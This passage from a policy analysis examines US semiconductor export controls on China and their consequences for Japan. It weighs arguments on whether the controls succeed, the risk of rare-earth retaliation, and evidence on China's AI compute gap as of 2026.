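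There is also a dispute about what would count as success. A later paper by the same scholar, Kawase (2025), *U.S. Semiconductor Export Restrictions on China*, contrasts two descriptions of the American aim. One is a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict control of a few dangerous technologies and normal trade in everything else. The other is to keep as large a lead as possible. Japan can accept the first fairly easily, because its companies would know what they could sell. The second has no natural end, because each time China catches up with the older machines, the US government has a reason to ask Japan to stop selling the next ones.

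Another worry is that controls make China stronger in the long run. *Sino-American Friction and the Threat to the Global Semiconductor Industry*, an essay on the Japanese website nippon.com, argues that the October 2022 rules fail to achieve their aim and may not benefit the West. According to the essay, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to buy inferior Chinese machines before 2022. Once they couldn't be sure of getting foreign ones, they had to help local suppliers improve, and those suppliers may one day compete with Tokyo Electron everywhere. The JST presentation argues more cautiously that American action sped up China's effort to build its own supply chain in some ways and slowed it in others.

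Supporters of the controls can reply that China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, since its government published a plan for one in 2014. The controls therefore didn't create the ambition, though they probably led some private companies that had been happy with American chips to buy Chinese ones. Both sides can be right if the controls hold China back for five or ten years and leave it more independent after that. Japan would then have to decide how to use the extra time.

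三浦 (2024), in *脱「中国依存」は可能か*, questions whether the separation has gone as far as the news suggests. Qualcomm, the American designer of phone chips, still earned more than 60% of its revenue from China, and a Chinese phone maker was using Qualcomm's newest high-end chip. This shows that the two countries' chip industries are still connected, but it is poor evidence that the controls on AI have failed, because people don't use phone chips to train large models.

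Retaliation could harm Japan beyond lost sales. 정 reports that China has restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, since April 2025. American imports of Chinese rare-earth compounds and metals averaged 19.3 tonnes a month from November 2025 to September 2026, a quarter of the earlier level. Reuters has suggested that China might use rare-earth restrictions again if the new limits on remote computing hurt its AI companies. Japanese carmakers and electronics firms also need these metals, so they could suffer from a dispute over data centres in Malaysia in which Japan had no part.

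### A claim from 2023, checked against 2026

Tatsuhito Tokuchi, a fellow at a Japanese think tank, wrote a column for *The Japan Times* on 23 March 2023 headlined *China determined not to be slowed by U.S. chip controls* (Tokuchi, 2023). The headline describes an intention, but readers would naturally also take it as a forecast. More than three and a half years later, there is enough evidence to test whether the controls slowed China.

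The determination was real, and the export controls have not stopped Chinese AI. If IDC is right that Nvidia's share of the market is 34%, Chinese firms now sell most of the AI chips that go into Chinese data centres. DeepSeek runs part of its service on Huawei chips.

But China does seem to have been slowed in building up total computing power, which is what the controls targeted. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. China has plenty of electricity, so a lack of power isn't the reason for the gap. Two data centres can't fully represent two countries, and China may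 spread its chips over more sites, but a fourteenfold gap is too big for that to explain entirely.

The behaviour of Chinese buyers is perhaps better evidence than any estimate. Exporters wouldn't have applied to send 3.4 million American chips to China if customers there were happy with local ones, and Chinese companies wouldn't rent computers in Malaysia if they had enough at home. Nvidia's accounts, which 정 cites, show $11.05 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong, about 9.5% of its total. Because Nvidia counts by headquarters, that figure can include sales of chips that never went to China.

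As a forecast, the headline was about half right. China didn't give up and wasn't stopped, but it has less computing power than it wants. It is uncertain how much of that shortage the controls caused, because nobody knows how many chips Huawei would have made, or how many American chips China would have bought, without them. The Institute for Progress's estimate for the end of 2027 will be easier to check. If the new rule works, overseas data centres should supply well under a third of China's AI computing power by then. Their share could be that low because Chinese companies have lost the overseas capacity or because Huawei has replaced it, and only the first would be a success for the United States.
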